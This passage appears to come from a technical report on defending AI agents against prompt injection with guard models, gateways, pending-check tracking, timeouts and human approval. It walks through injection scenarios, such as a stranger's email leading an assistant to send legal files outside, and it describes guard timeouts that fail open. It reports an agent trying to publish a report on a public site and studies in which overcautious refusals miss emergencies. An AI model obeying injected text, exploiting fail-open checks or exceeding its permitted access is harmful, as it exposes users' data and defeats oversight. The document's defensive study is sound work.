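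Adding the 8B guard cut the success rate of attacks on a browser agent running Gemini 2.0 Pro from between 84 and 97 percent, depending on the website, to zero. For an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate fell from between 17 and 37 percent to at most 1.7 percent. The guard missed about 12 percent of VPI-Bench attacks when tested alone, so the agents probably ignored some injections, or the guard had another chance to catch them at a later step.

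The researchers also planted an instruction aimed at the guard. Detection mostly improved, though the 8B version's detection rate on EIA fell from 93.7 to 90.2 percent when the instruction came at the end of the page. They tested only one fixed instruction and did not test an attacker who adapts to the guard. In the two ordinary failures they describe, the guard identified the injected instruction in its written reasoning but later concluded that the page was harmless.

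#### When the overlap hides the delay

The 4B guard took an average of 2.15 seconds on one NVIDIA H200 processor, and the 8B guard took 3.24. The agents took 5.43 to 7.74 seconds to produce each action. If the two run in parallel, even the slower guard would finish about 2.2 seconds before the fastest agent's action was ready, so on average the check would add no delay.

A parallel check delays the agent if the guard takes longer than the agent does to write its action. In tests by Le and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 took 5.88 seconds as a judge, which would delay the fastest of these agents by about 0.45 seconds. An agent that could write an action in one second would wait 1.2 seconds for the 4B guard and 2.2 seconds for the 8B guard at every step.

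A guard that is fast enough on average can still delay individual steps when a page is long or a server is busy, and an early verdict on the next step doesn't recover the lost time. A team should therefore measure how often the verdict arrives after the action is ready, using its own agent and traffic. If the gateway must also check the proposed action, that check can't start until the action is complete, so it adds further delay.

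### Running a tool before the verdict

Researchers have studied early tool calls mainly as a way to make agents faster. Their methods deal with much the same problem that a pending security check creates, because in both cases the system starts work it may have to discard.

Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, built assistants that start calling tools while the user is still speaking. The researchers sorted the tools by hand into those that only read information, which run immediately, and those that change something, which wait for a commit point. That point comes when the user has finished and the model has stopped revising its earlier calls. With large cloud models, the method made the assistants 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with a minor loss of accuracy.

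In a gateway, the commit point for a call would be the moment when every check it depends on has come back clear.

*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also allows some early actions that change files. The system predicts a command that a coding agent will need and runs it in an isolated copy of the agent's environment. It keeps the result only if the agent then requests exactly that command and the real environment still matches the state that was copied. It doesn't run commands early if it can't isolate their effects, which would exclude sending an email. In replays of recorded tasks, it cut average total time by 11.8 to 32.5 percent, with larger reductions when the agent's model generated text faster.

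The recordings also suggest that the slow calls are the ones worth starting before the verdict. Only 17 percent of calls took a second or longer, but they accounted for 97 percent of the total tool time. A gateway could make most quick calls wait for the verdict and lose very little time.

Both systems are designed for calls that turn out to be mistaken or unnecessary. In an injection, an attacker may have chosen the call, so running it early requires stricter conditions. The isolated copy should have no network access and no credentials, because discarding it can't recover data that has already left. For the same reason, a gateway shouldn't run a "read-only" lookup on an outside site while a check is pending. An internal lookup can run early if the gateway holds the result back until the check passes, or can roll back the agent's context.

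### Keeping track of pending checks

To apply the rule, the gateway has to track which checks each action depends on. Each check is pending, cleared, flagged or expired (no verdict arrived before the deadline).

1. When untrusted text arrives, the gateway opens a check with its own identifier, stores a fingerprint of the exact text, and sets the state to pending.
2. Once the model has read the text, the gateway attaches the identifier to everything the agent produces. This includes tool calls and their results, drafts, files, saved notes and messages to other agents.
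3. Before running a call, the gateway looks up all the identifiers attached to it. If any check is flagged, the gateway refuses the call. If all are cleared, the call goes on to any other checks that it needs. If any is pending or expired, the gateway runs the call only if it can contain or undo the effects, and otherwise holds it.
4. When a check clears, the gateway removes its identifier and looks again at the calls it was holding.
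5. When a check is flagged, the gateway stops the session, cancels waiting calls, discards held results and undoes completed changes, starting with the latest.
6. When the deadline passes, the gateway marks the check as expired and keeps holding the irreversible calls, or sends them to a person. If a verdict arrives after that, the gateway still acts on it.

The fingerprint prevents the gateway from applying a verdict to text that has since changed, such as a web page that may show different content the second time the agent opens it. In step 3, the gateway should look up the states and start the call as a single operation, so that a flag can't arrive between the two.

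Identifiers also have to persist after the session ends. If the agent saves a note based on the stranger's email and another agent reads it the next day, the second agent's actions depend on the email too. The gateway should quarantine a flagged session by blocking its tool calls and preventing other agents from using anything it saved. It can then trace the identifier to find other sessions that have already used the saved data.

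Cancelling a call may not stop it. A remote server may have already accepted a payment when the gateway asks to cancel it, so the gateway should record the outcome as unknown until it has confirmed what happened. Cancellation also can't remove text that the model has already read. Hooper and colleagues cancel any calls that depend on a cancelled call, but they discard the cancelled call's result only if it hasn't yet entered the model's context. After a security flag, the gateway must also restore a copy of the context saved before the flagged text arrived.

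Undoing a change can also cause damage. If a colleague has edited a file since the agent changed it, restoring the old version would erase the colleague's work. Before restoring the file, the gateway should compare its current version with the one the agent left, and ask a person if the two versions differ.

### A verdict that arrives two steps late

Suppose the guard model is busy and takes 20 seconds to check the stranger's email. The assistant's model takes 5 seconds to write each tool call, and each tool takes 1 second to run. The gateway has saved the conversation from before the messages arrived, so it lets the assistant read the results of internal tools during the check.

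| Time | What the assistant does | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Receives the morning's messages | Opens check 17 on the stranger's email |
| 5 s | Asks to search the mailbox for legal correspondence | Attaches check 17 and allows the internal search |
| 11 s | Asks to save a draft to the stranger's address | Attaches check 17, allows the draft and records how to delete it |
| 17 s | Asks to send the draft | Holds the call because check 17 is pending |
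| 20 s | Waits | Receives the verdict that the email is an injection |

When the verdict arrives, the assistant has already carried out two steps of the attack. The gateway cancels the sending call before any mail leaves the company, deletes the draft, and restores the conversation without the mailbox results or the stranger's email. It can then let the assistant summarise the other messages and tell the manager that it withheld one.

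If the email had been harmless and the manager had asked for the same three steps, the sending call would have waited only 3 seconds, from second 17 to second 20. Waiting for the verdict at the start would have added 20 seconds.

The cleanup works only if the draft is private. If the manager shares her drafts folder with a colleague, the colleague could have read or sent the draft during those nine seconds. If the folder copies itself to an outside service, deleting the draft may leave that copy in place. In either case, saving a draft isn't safely reversible, and the gateway should have held the save at 11 seconds.

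### Parallel and asynchronous modes in current products

Vendors use the word "parallel" for modes that give different protection. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes checks in its agent-building toolkit, the Agents SDK. Input guardrails run alongside the agent by default, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a guardrail raises a flag. That default breaks the rule if the agent has any irreversible tool. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the guardrails to finish.

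Neither setting would inspect the stranger's email, because input guardrails check only the user's input to the first agent. The SDK's tool guardrails can inspect a call before it runs and its result afterwards, but they apply only to tools that the developer defines as functions. They don't cover OpenAI's hosted tools or the SDK's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends placing the check next to the tool that has the side effect. If a call needs human approval, the SDK can pause the run, save its state, and resume it when the decision arrives.

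According to *Guardrails* from LiteLLM, a gateway for language-model traffic, the `during_call` mode runs the check alongside the model but doesn't return the response until the check finishes. Since the model's tool calls are part of that response, an agent that runs its own tools can't start them before the verdict. Tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers could still run before the check finishes.

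This mode can block a request but can't reliably edit one. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* notes that edits may come after the request has left, so a team that wants to remove private data has to run the check first. The documentation isn't entirely consistent about blocking. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, which covers a check from the security company Gray Swan, describes `during_call` as monitoring "without blocking". A team should send a known test injection through its own setup to see whether it is blocked. The Gray Swan check also fails open by default, with a 30-second time limit, so the operator has to change the fail-open setting to keep irreversible calls from proceeding when a check times out.

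LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* describes a mode called `post_mcp_call` for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. The gateway runs the tool, then scans the result before the model reads it. This works for a tool that reads a mailbox, but the scan comes too late to stop a payment. MCP tool calls don't inherit the guardrails chosen for the request that led to them, so an operator has to switch the guardrail on by default.

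LiteLLM's `logging_only` mode runs the check afterwards and records verdicts without blocking anything. If the scan flags the request, LiteLLM by default doesn't scan the model's response. An auditor would then see that the request was flagged but have no verdict on the response. A separate setting makes LiteLLM scan the response anyway.

Amazon Bedrock and Azure OpenAI, two cloud services for running language models, can asynchronously filter text that is streamed to the user piece by piece. By default, Bedrock holds each piece until its filter has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock sends each piece immediately and blocks only the pieces that follow a detected violation. It can't mask sensitive information in this mode. Azure's asynchronous filter also sends text without holding it. Microsoft guarantees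 a signal within about 1,000 characters of a violation, and the stream stops when the signal arrives.

For a chatbot, this means a user may see a short stretch of unsuitable text. An agent's complete tool call, with a stranger's address and a short message, can easily fit within 1,000 characters. If the agent's software runs each call as soon as the model finishes writing it, the message may be sent before the filter responds. Developers should use the buffered mode for any response that may contain a tool call.

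## How much time model-based review adds to tool calls

Running checks in parallel reduces the delay the guard model adds, but a payment or an outgoing email still has to wait for the result of its check. The wait depends on how much text the guard model reads and writes, how many calls need review, and how busy the model is.

### Inside a single review

The time for one review has four parts:

review time = network + queue + (tokens read ÷ reading speed) + (tokens written ÷ writing speed)

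Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, so each written token takes far longer. The table assumes 0.1 seconds of network time, no queue, and a model that reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 50.

| What the guard model reads and writes | Reading | Writing | Total with network |
|---|---|---|---|
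| 20,000-token transcript, 100-token explanation | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Same, with all but the last 1,000 tokens cached | 0.1 s | 2.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Same cached transcript, one-token verdict | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.2 s |
| 2,000-token extract with no cache, one-token verdict | 0.2 s | 0.02 s | 0.3 s |

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured how much time a written explanation adds. Its guard model gave a decision, a reason and sometimes a question for the user, which took an average of 78 tokens and 1.57 seconds per step. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, wrote about three tokens and took 0.15 seconds on the same type of processor. If the two models write equally fast, each extra token took about 19 milliseconds. The agent took 3.75 seconds per step, so the longer answer added 42 percent to that time and the shorter one added 4 percent. But when a guard answers "unsafe" without a reason,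 whoever handles the alert has to work out what was wrong.

A gateway can avoid most of this writing by requesting an explanation only when necessary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard model that first gives a one-token verdict, then writes out its reasoning only for actions it flagged. The two prompts are identical except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all the prompt processing from the first.

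With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that begin with exactly the same text. The guard's instructions and the older part of the transcript should therefore come first, and the new call last. If the prompt opens with the current time, the opening text changes and the model has to process the whole prompt again.

Without caching, if each of 40 steps adds 1,000 tokens and the guard model rereads the whole transcript every time, it reads 820,000 tokens in total, although the final transcript has only 40,000. Caching helps less when the gateway sends only a few calls to the guard model, because providers usually delete stored prompts after a period without use. In that case, sending a short extract of the transcript saves time more reliably.

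Smaller models usually process and generate text faster, but a team should measure the models it is considering. Zhang and colleagues tested five hosted models as judges on the same 450 inputs, and their median times ranged from 1.5 to 9.2 seconds. The slowest, DeepSeek-V4, was less accurate than the fastest, GPT-4o.

### The delay over a whole task

When the agent waits for every check, the average delay over a task is:

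added delay = calls checked × (first-pass time + dispatch rate × guard time)

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls, of which 24 are exempt from checks. The gateway runs a first pass on the other 16, taking 0.3 seconds per call, and sends 10 percent of them to the guard model, which takes 3 seconds per call. The added delay is 16 × (0.3 + 0.1 × 3), or 9.6 seconds.

| Arrangement | Average added delay |
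|---|---|
| Guard model reviews all 40 calls | 120 s |
| Guard model reviews the 16 calls that aren't exempt | 48 s |
| First pass on all 40 calls, guard model on 10 percent | 24 s |
| First pass on the 16 calls, guard model on 10 percent | 9.6 s |

*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured coding agents on several benchmarks. The average task took between 21.5 and 95.4 seconds, depending on the benchmark, with 7 to 37 rounds of model and tool calls. A 9.6-second delay would add about 10 percent to a 95-second task, and a 120-second delay would more than double the total time.

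The first pass accounts for half of the 9.6-second delay, and a faster detector could remove most of that half. The small classifier in *AgentRedBench* (2026) took a median of 39 milliseconds per tool result on an ordinary processor. At that speed, the total delay in the example would fall to 5.4 seconds, and nearly all of it would come from the guard model.

The delay also varies by task. If dispatches are independent, about 19 percent of tasks have no dispatches and wait only 4.8 seconds for the first pass, and about 7 percent have four or more and wait at least 16.8 seconds.

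When the check on a tool result runs while the agent's model writes its next call, the delay is:

added delay per result = the larger of 0 and (checking time − writing time)

If checks run while the agent's model writes for 2 seconds, a result that goes to the guard model adds 1.3 seconds instead of 3.3, and one that gets only the first pass adds no delay. For 16 tool results, the total delay falls from 9.6 to about 2.1 seconds. The formula applies to individual times, not averages. If the agent's model always writes for 3 seconds, a guard model that takes 1 second half the time and 5 seconds the other half adds an average of 1 second per review, even though its average time is also 3 seconds.

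#### When a first pass saves time

A first pass saves time only if it takes less time than the guard calls it avoids:

first-pass time < (1 − dispatch rate) × guard time

In the 40-call example, a first pass saves time if it takes less than 2.7 seconds, so a 0.3-second pass is well worth running. If the gateway dispatched 95 percent of calls, that limit would fall to 0.15 seconds and the same pass would slow the agent down.

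Zhang and colleagues derive a similar break-even condition for SCOUT, which uses a predictor to choose detectors for each input. The predictor adds 0.025 seconds to every input. The light detectors handled 43 percent of inputs, taking about 0.06 seconds for each, compared with 1.46 for the judge. That saves an average of 0.60 seconds across all inputs, far more than the predictor adds. By this formula, SCOUT would save time unless the judge handled more than about 98 percent of inputs. The calculation uses median times and a predictor running on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, so a team would need to repeat it with its own hardware.

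### Measured overhead in agent tasks

The judge in *Agent-Sentry* took 1.2 seconds per call, and an average task had two calls that might need review. Judging both added 2.4 seconds. The full system used the judge for only 3.1 percent of decisions and added an average of 0.073 seconds per task, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

The formula can also leave out a large part of the overhead. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks a coding agent's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open files, start programs or use the network. An average task without an attack produced 28,167 checks. Fixed rules settled 96.7 percent of them, and reused verdicts settled nearly all the rest, leaving 7.8 for the guard model. At 3.3 seconds each, those reviews take about 26 seconds, but the average task took 48 seconds longer, rising from 60 to 108. The other 22 seconds may come from intercepting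 so many system calls, at less than a millisecond each, or from the agent taking different steps.

Without the rules and the reused verdicts, the guard model would have reviewed about 28,164 requests per task, which would have taken more than 25 hours. But reusing verdicts carries some risk. In one run, the guard model approved reading a system file and extended the approval to the whole directory, which later let a malicious tool read another file there without a new review. Reused approvals let through 2 of the 340 attacks in the tests.

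*ToolFence* (2026) measured these savings separately. Its system writes rules from the user's request and sends a call to a judge only when the rules don't settle it. The table shows the results with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, on tasks that included attacks.

| Configuration | Judge calls per task | Running time, relative to no defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 1.0 | 45.4% |
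| Judge on every call | 2.8 | 3.6 | 7.0% |
| Full system | 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.1% |
| Full system without reused approvals | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.1% |
| Full system without automatic approval of local reads | 1.6 | 2.2 | 5.1% |

Reusing approvals and exempting local reads each removed nearly half the judge calls without letting more attacks succeed. A version that never called the judge still took 1.5 times as long as the undefended agent, so most of the remaining overhead probably comes from other parts of the system.

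The number of calls that need review also depends on the agent's work. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two guards that review only calls that change something. They added an average of 0.69 and 0.91 model calls per conversation, and at most six in any conversation. A coding agent that constantly edits files would need many more reviews under the same rule unless the gateway exempted some edits.

### What the tokens cost

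Guard calls in *AgentBouncer* cost about $0.0005 each and $0.0036 per task. They raised the total model cost by 38 percent, a large share only because the agent's own tokens cost less than a cent per task. AgentSentinel, an earlier system tested on the same tasks, made 63.7 guard calls per task and raised the cost by 364 percent.

The earlier threshold calculations used a price of 5 cents per guard call, including waiting time. At $60 an hour, three seconds of a person's time costs 5 cents, about a hundred times as much as the tokens in an *AgentBouncer* review. If nobody is waiting, as when an agent works overnight, it is worth checking more calls. With a guard call at $0.0005 and a possible loss of $1,000, the lower threshold falls from 0.017 to 0.011 percent, but no further, because false alarms still cost money.

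Some defences repeat part of the agent's work and use far more tokens. *AgentSentry* (2026), a different system from *Agent-Sentry*, replays steps to check whether outside text influenced a tool call. On harmless tasks, it raised the average token count from 4,654 to 11,698 and the average time from 17 to 38 seconds.

Measurements taken under attack can understate how many tokens a defence adds in ordinary use. *AttriGuard* (2026), which also tests what caused each tool call, roughly doubled the agent's tokens with a Llama model but barely raised them with Gemini. Blocking an attack early saved tokens that the undefended Gemini agent used to carry out the attacker's instructions. Most real tasks contain no attack, so operators should estimate token use from measurements on harmless tasks. On those, the defence in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) used 1.45 times as many tokens as the undefended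 agent.

According to Anthropic's documentation, separate guard calls in Claude Code count towards token usage on enterprise plans and accounts billed through an API. Each call includes the proposed action and part of the transcript.

### Slow calls in long tasks

People are more likely to notice a guard model's slowest reviews, but its average review time is a poor guide to how long those take. Engineers usually report these slow times as percentiles. If the 99th percentile is 20 seconds, 1 percent of reviews take longer than that.

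The more reviews a task needs, the more likely it is that at least one will be slow. If the guard model reviews 40 calls and the review times are independent, the chance that at least one review is among the slowest 1 percent is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. With exemptions and a 10 percent dispatch rate, the same task needs 1.6 reviews on average, and the chance falls to about 1.6 percent. In practice, slow reviews tend to cluster when a server is busy, so fewer tasks encounter one, but those that do may encounter several.

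*TraceLab* (2026) measured the overhead of 253,391 tool calls from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, meaning the time around each call that wasn't spent running the tool. The average was 1.11 seconds, raised by a small share of slow calls. Half the calls had at most 0.13 seconds of overhead, and 90 percent had at most 0.24, but the 99th percentile was 10 seconds. The paper suggests that approvals, by people or automated checks, cause the long waits.

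Slow calls matter much less with first-pass detectors. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) averaged 33 milliseconds, with a 99th percentile of 99 milliseconds. If every check took 99 milliseconds, the checks would add only about 4 seconds to a task with 40 calls.

Having a model review every step can make tasks take much longer. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) added a model that gives an agent feedback on its tool calls, to catch mistakes rather than injections. On simulated customer-service tasks with about 40 turns each, the median time rose from 116 to 259 seconds, and the 95th percentile from 469 to 988 seconds.

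Reviewing the same step repeatedly also causes long waits. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the guard can send a plan back to the agent for revision and then check it again. This added an average of 5.1 seconds per step and a maximum of 24 seconds. The longest delays usually occurred when the context was long and the guard had used all its allowed attempts. A gateway can limit this delay by allowing only one revision before it refuses the call or asks a person.

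### Queues and bursts of suspicious traffic

Suppose a company's agents make 100 calls a minute that need checking, and one guard model reviews dispatched calls one at a time. At 3 seconds each, it can handle 20 a minute. Its load is the share of that capacity in use. If calls arrive at random and review times vary in the way that the simplest queueing model assumes, the average wait before a review starts is:

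queue time = review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

| Dispatch rate | Load | Average wait in the queue | Wait plus review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 1 s | 4 s |
| 10% | 50% | 3 s | 6 s |
| 16% | 80% | 12 s | 15 s |
| 18% | 90% | 27 s | 30 s |
| 19% | 95% | 57 s | 60 s |

At a dispatch rate of 10 percent, queueing doubles the time each review takes, so the delay for the 40-call task is 14.4 seconds instead of 9.6. At 18 percent, the delay is about 91 seconds, because more calls go to the guard model and each one waits longer. Above 20 percent, calls arrive faster than the guard model can review them. At 25 percent, the backlog grows by five calls a minute, and after ten minutes a new call waits about two and a half minutes.

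Such a burst can happen without an attack. If a newsletter about prompt injection reaches a thousand mailboxes, the first-pass detector may flag every copy, so average traffic is a poor guide to how much capacity the guard model needs. Many systems can process several reviews at once, which shortens waits at a given load, but they still slow sharply near full capacity.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the judge's load as requests per second times seconds per request, divided by the number of judges running in parallel. SCOUT reduced this load by 43 percent on a test set made up mostly of attacks, so the saving on ordinary traffic could differ. They leave bursts and tail delays to a separate study of each production system.

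The gateway can reuse a verdict for identical copies of a text if the guard model judged only the text and not the user's request. It can also prioritize reviews of irreversible calls and limit how many reviews one session can have in the queue. While the queue is long, it can raise the dispatch threshold for minor, reversible actions, but doing so for payments would weaken the check when attacks may be more common.

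### When no verdict arrives

Every inline check needs a deadline, because a guard model may be overloaded or unreachable, or may return an answer the gateway can't read. A deadline at the 99th percentile of normal review times would cut off about 1 percent of reviews. How the gateway handles a call whose review is cut off should depend on what the call could do.

| Proposed action | When the deadline passes | What can still go wrong |
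|---|---|---|
| Look up internal data | Run the lookup but withhold the result | The agent may have to stop until the guard model recovers |
| Save a private draft | Save it, record how to delete it, and keep the check open | Someone may use the draft before a late verdict arrives |
| Send an outside message or make a payment | Hold the call, retry once, then ask a person | An urgent message may arrive too late |
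| Use a password or access key | Refuse the call | A legitimate task may fail |

Failing open is most dangerous when suspicious traffic has overloaded the guard model, because the gateway then lets calls through unchecked when attacks are more likely. An attacker could also cause the overload on purpose. The agent keeps completing tasks, so nobody may notice that the checks have stopped. The gateway should count each missing verdict and alert an operator when the number rises.

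Failing closed on everything can leave an agent unable to do most of its work. *AgentBouncer* tested a system with no guard model that denied every request its fixed rules didn't allow. No attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary coding tasks the agent completed fell from 72.9 to 8.2 percent, because it could no longer save changes to files. If this happens during an outage, operators may turn the whole gate off. To prevent that, the gateway should have enough fixed rules to let the agent continue its routine work.

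According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action if a required review returns no verdict, and it can end the agent's turn after ten consecutive responses without a verdict. Most file reads and edits in the project folder can continue because they don't need a review.

Retries can make an overload worse. If the gateway retries every timed-out call while the first request is still queued, the guard model gets up to twice the work. The gateway should either keep the original request open or cancel it and wait briefly before retrying.

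### Copilot Studio's one-second limit

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, lets an organisation connect an outside threat-detection service that reviews each tool call before it runs. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, the service must respond in less than 1,000 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the agent treats the missing response as "allow" and runs the tool.

Microsoft's administrator guide, which is marked as prerelease, describes a setting for late responses and errors. The default is "Allow the agent to respond", and the alternative is "Block the query". A note in the same guide states that the agent runs the tool if no decision arrives within one second, but the note doesn't mention the setting and probably describes the default. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for a security product that uses this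 interface, Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator has configured. An administrator who chooses blocking should test it with a harmless tool and a service set to respond late.

One second is too short for many prompted judges, including GPT-4o in tests by Zhang and colleagues and the general models in tests by Le and colleagues. With the default setting, a service that waited for such a judge would miss the deadline on most calls, and the agent would run the tools anyway. The service's log could still list "block" verdicts for those calls, so an auditor should compare the log with a record of which tools ran.

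A service can give its guard model a shorter deadline, such as 800 milliseconds, to avoid relying on the administrator's one setting for every action. If the guard model misses that deadline, the service can use the tool name and inputs that Copilot Studio sends with each request to allow an internal lookup but block a payment. The administrator's setting then matters only when the service itself fails or the network is slow. Blocks should still be rare, because the agent stops work after one and tells the user that their message was blocked.

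## When to ask for approval or stronger authentication

When an outside service blocks a call in Copilot Studio, the agent stops, so one false alarm ends a legitimate task. A gateway can respond in several other ways.

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the call | The check found nothing, or little damage is possible | A missed attack goes ahead |
| Allow it and warn the agent | A tool result looks suspicious but the task depends on it | The agent ignores the warning |
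| Narrow the agent's permissions | The agent has read a stranger's text and can finish with fewer tools | A later legitimate step fails |
| Deny the call and let the agent try another way | The task is legitimate but this action isn't safe | The agent does the same harm by another route |
| Step up | Only the user knows whether the action is right | The user approves without reading |
| End the session | An injection has clearly redirected the agent | The user loses unfinished work |

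A warning is easy to add and lets the agent use the rest of a suspicious document. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a probe that scans what the agent retrieves and adds a warning to the agent's context if the text looks like an injection. But the injection targets the same model that reads the warning, so the gateway still has to check any irreversible call that follows. Narrowing permissions, for example by removing the mail-sending tool, doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

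A denial should state how much it forbids. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, distinguishes between forbidding one action, such as reading a password file, and forbidding anything that requires the password. If the gateway tells the email assistant only that it can't forward the legal correspondence, the assistant may put the same files in a public folder. Anthropic reports a similar case inside the company, where an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site because an upload to an internal drive had failed. The automated check denied this and asked the user what to do next.

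Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This lets a legitimate task continue when the check is wrong, but it also sends the most suspicious sessions to people, who did much worse than the check in Anthropic's own test. If an injection is causing the blocks, it is safer to end the session and restart from a copy of the context saved before the injected text arrived.

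### Step-up authentication and step-up authorization

Step-up started as a way to require a stronger or more recent login. Under OAuth, the usual standard for letting software act on someone's account, the software presents an access token with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) gives the example of a shop that requires a stronger login for expensive purchases.

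The shop's server refuses the request with the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. It can specify the kind of login it needs (`acr_values`), the maximum number of seconds since the last login (`max_age`), or both. The software sends the user to log in, receives a new token that records how and when she logged in, and repeats the request. Renewing a token in the background doesn't reset the recorded login time, so an agent that has run since yesterday can't pass off yesterday's login as a new one.

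Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July revision of the MCP text, has a "Step-Up Authorization Flow" that handles missing permissions rather than stronger authentication. If a token lacks a permission, the server returns `insufficient_scope` and lists the permissions the call needs. The client then requests a token with both those permissions and the ones it requested before, and retries the call. The text doesn't include RFC 9470 in its list of standards.

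WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) warns developers not to confuse renewing a login with requesting more permissions. A client that responds to a stale login by requesting more permissions gives the agent more power when the user may have left their desk. WorkOS sells login software, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but its description matches the MCP text. The MCP flow also adds permissions without removing any, so a user who approves one file change may let the agent change other files until the token expires.

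### Is it the user, and does she want this?

A fresh login shows that the manager is present, but not that she wants to send legal correspondence to a stranger. In the email attack, the injected agent acts inside her own session. If her screen shows only "Confirm your identity to continue", she may touch the fingerprint reader and release the message.

Approval, by contrast, doesn't prove who gave it. A thief using the user's unlocked laptop can approve anything, and an agent that controls the user's browser might be able to click the approval button itself. For a large payment, the gateway should therefore ask for both a fresh login and approval of that payment, through a channel the agent can't operate, such as the user's phone.

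WorkOS recommends tying each approval to a verified user, a recent login and the exact operation, including a fingerprint of its arguments. Otherwise, an agent could obtain approval for a harmless call and use it for a different one. The approval should work once and expire soon. MCP lets a server send the user to a web page for this kind of confirmation. MCP requires the server to check who opens the link, because an attacker could send it to someone else.

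### What an approval request has to show

Many approval requests give people too little information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a bare "Allow this action?" forces users to guess. A command can be just as uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

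For the email attack, the request could look like this:

| Field | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Send one email with four messages from the legal department attached |
| Destination | An address outside the company that you have never written to |
| Source of the instruction | An email from an unknown sender, received at 8:52 |
| Your request | "Summarise this morning's messages" |
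| Can you undo it? | No |
| Expiry | Ten minutes, for this email only |

The gateway should fill in these fields from its own records, because an injected agent may describe the action in the attacker's terms.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the contents of a request matter. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

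Eighty volunteers each used one of four designs to judge six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
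| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further improvement from going from the log to a stated consequence might be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Stating the consequence didn't help at all when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work.

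### ClawGuard's approval queue

*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another gate for the OpenClaw agent. Before the agent uses any tool, its model reads the user's request and drafts rules about which websites, files and commands the task needs. The user can edit the draft before confirming it. No tool has returned anything yet, so an injection in a web page or email can't influence the rules. The organisation's bans, such as one on reading private login keys, override whatever the user allows.

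The gate then allows calls that the rules permit, blocks those they forbid, and puts the rest in an approval queue. The agent pauses until the user answers. If the user refuses or doesn't answer before the deadline, the gate blocks the call.

In tests on five models, the gate raised the average share of attacks prevented from 57 to 87 percent, 62 to 90 percent and 76 to 94 percent on three benchmarks with attacks hidden in tool descriptions, tool responses or skills (instruction files that an agent loads). The models resisted at least 92 percent of injections in web pages and files without the gate, and at least 99 percent with it. Some attacks that still succeeded only biased the agent's output, for example by inflating a score in a review, so there was no suspicious call to put in the queue.

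On ordinary tasks, the agent kept 87.4 percent of its original success rate when the gate refused every queued call, and 95.1 percent when it could get up to three approvals per task. Success fell most on web tasks, to 78.5 and 91.7 percent of the original rate.

In the security tests, every request for approval was refused, while the 95.1 percent figure depends on someone approving them, so the two results assume different users. A real user who approves enough calls to finish her work will also approve some attacks. Zhao, Li and colleagues didn't measure how many, or how burdensome approvals are over long use.

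### SentryBench's case against refusing more

*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tests agents that send public alerts, dispatch emergency crews and look up citizens' records. In this setting, a refusal can lead to someone's death. The threshold formulas can represent this with a high value for F, the loss from stopping a legitimate call.

The researchers compared two defences. One was a prompt telling the agent to escalate rather than act when in doubt. The other was a gate that sends a consequential call to a person only if a pattern detector has found signs of manipulation in outside text. The gate came with a prompt that marks outside text as untrusted.

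Making an agent more cautious about all requests prevents some attack damage, but the extra refusals also cause it to miss emergencies. If attacks rarely succeed anyway, the added caution prevents little damage. A gate triggered by a detector adds no refusals when the detector finds nothing, but it can't stop an attack that the detector misses.

| Model | Emergencies missed: no defence | Cautious prompt | Gate | Harm score: no defence | Cautious prompt | Gate |
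|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.66 |
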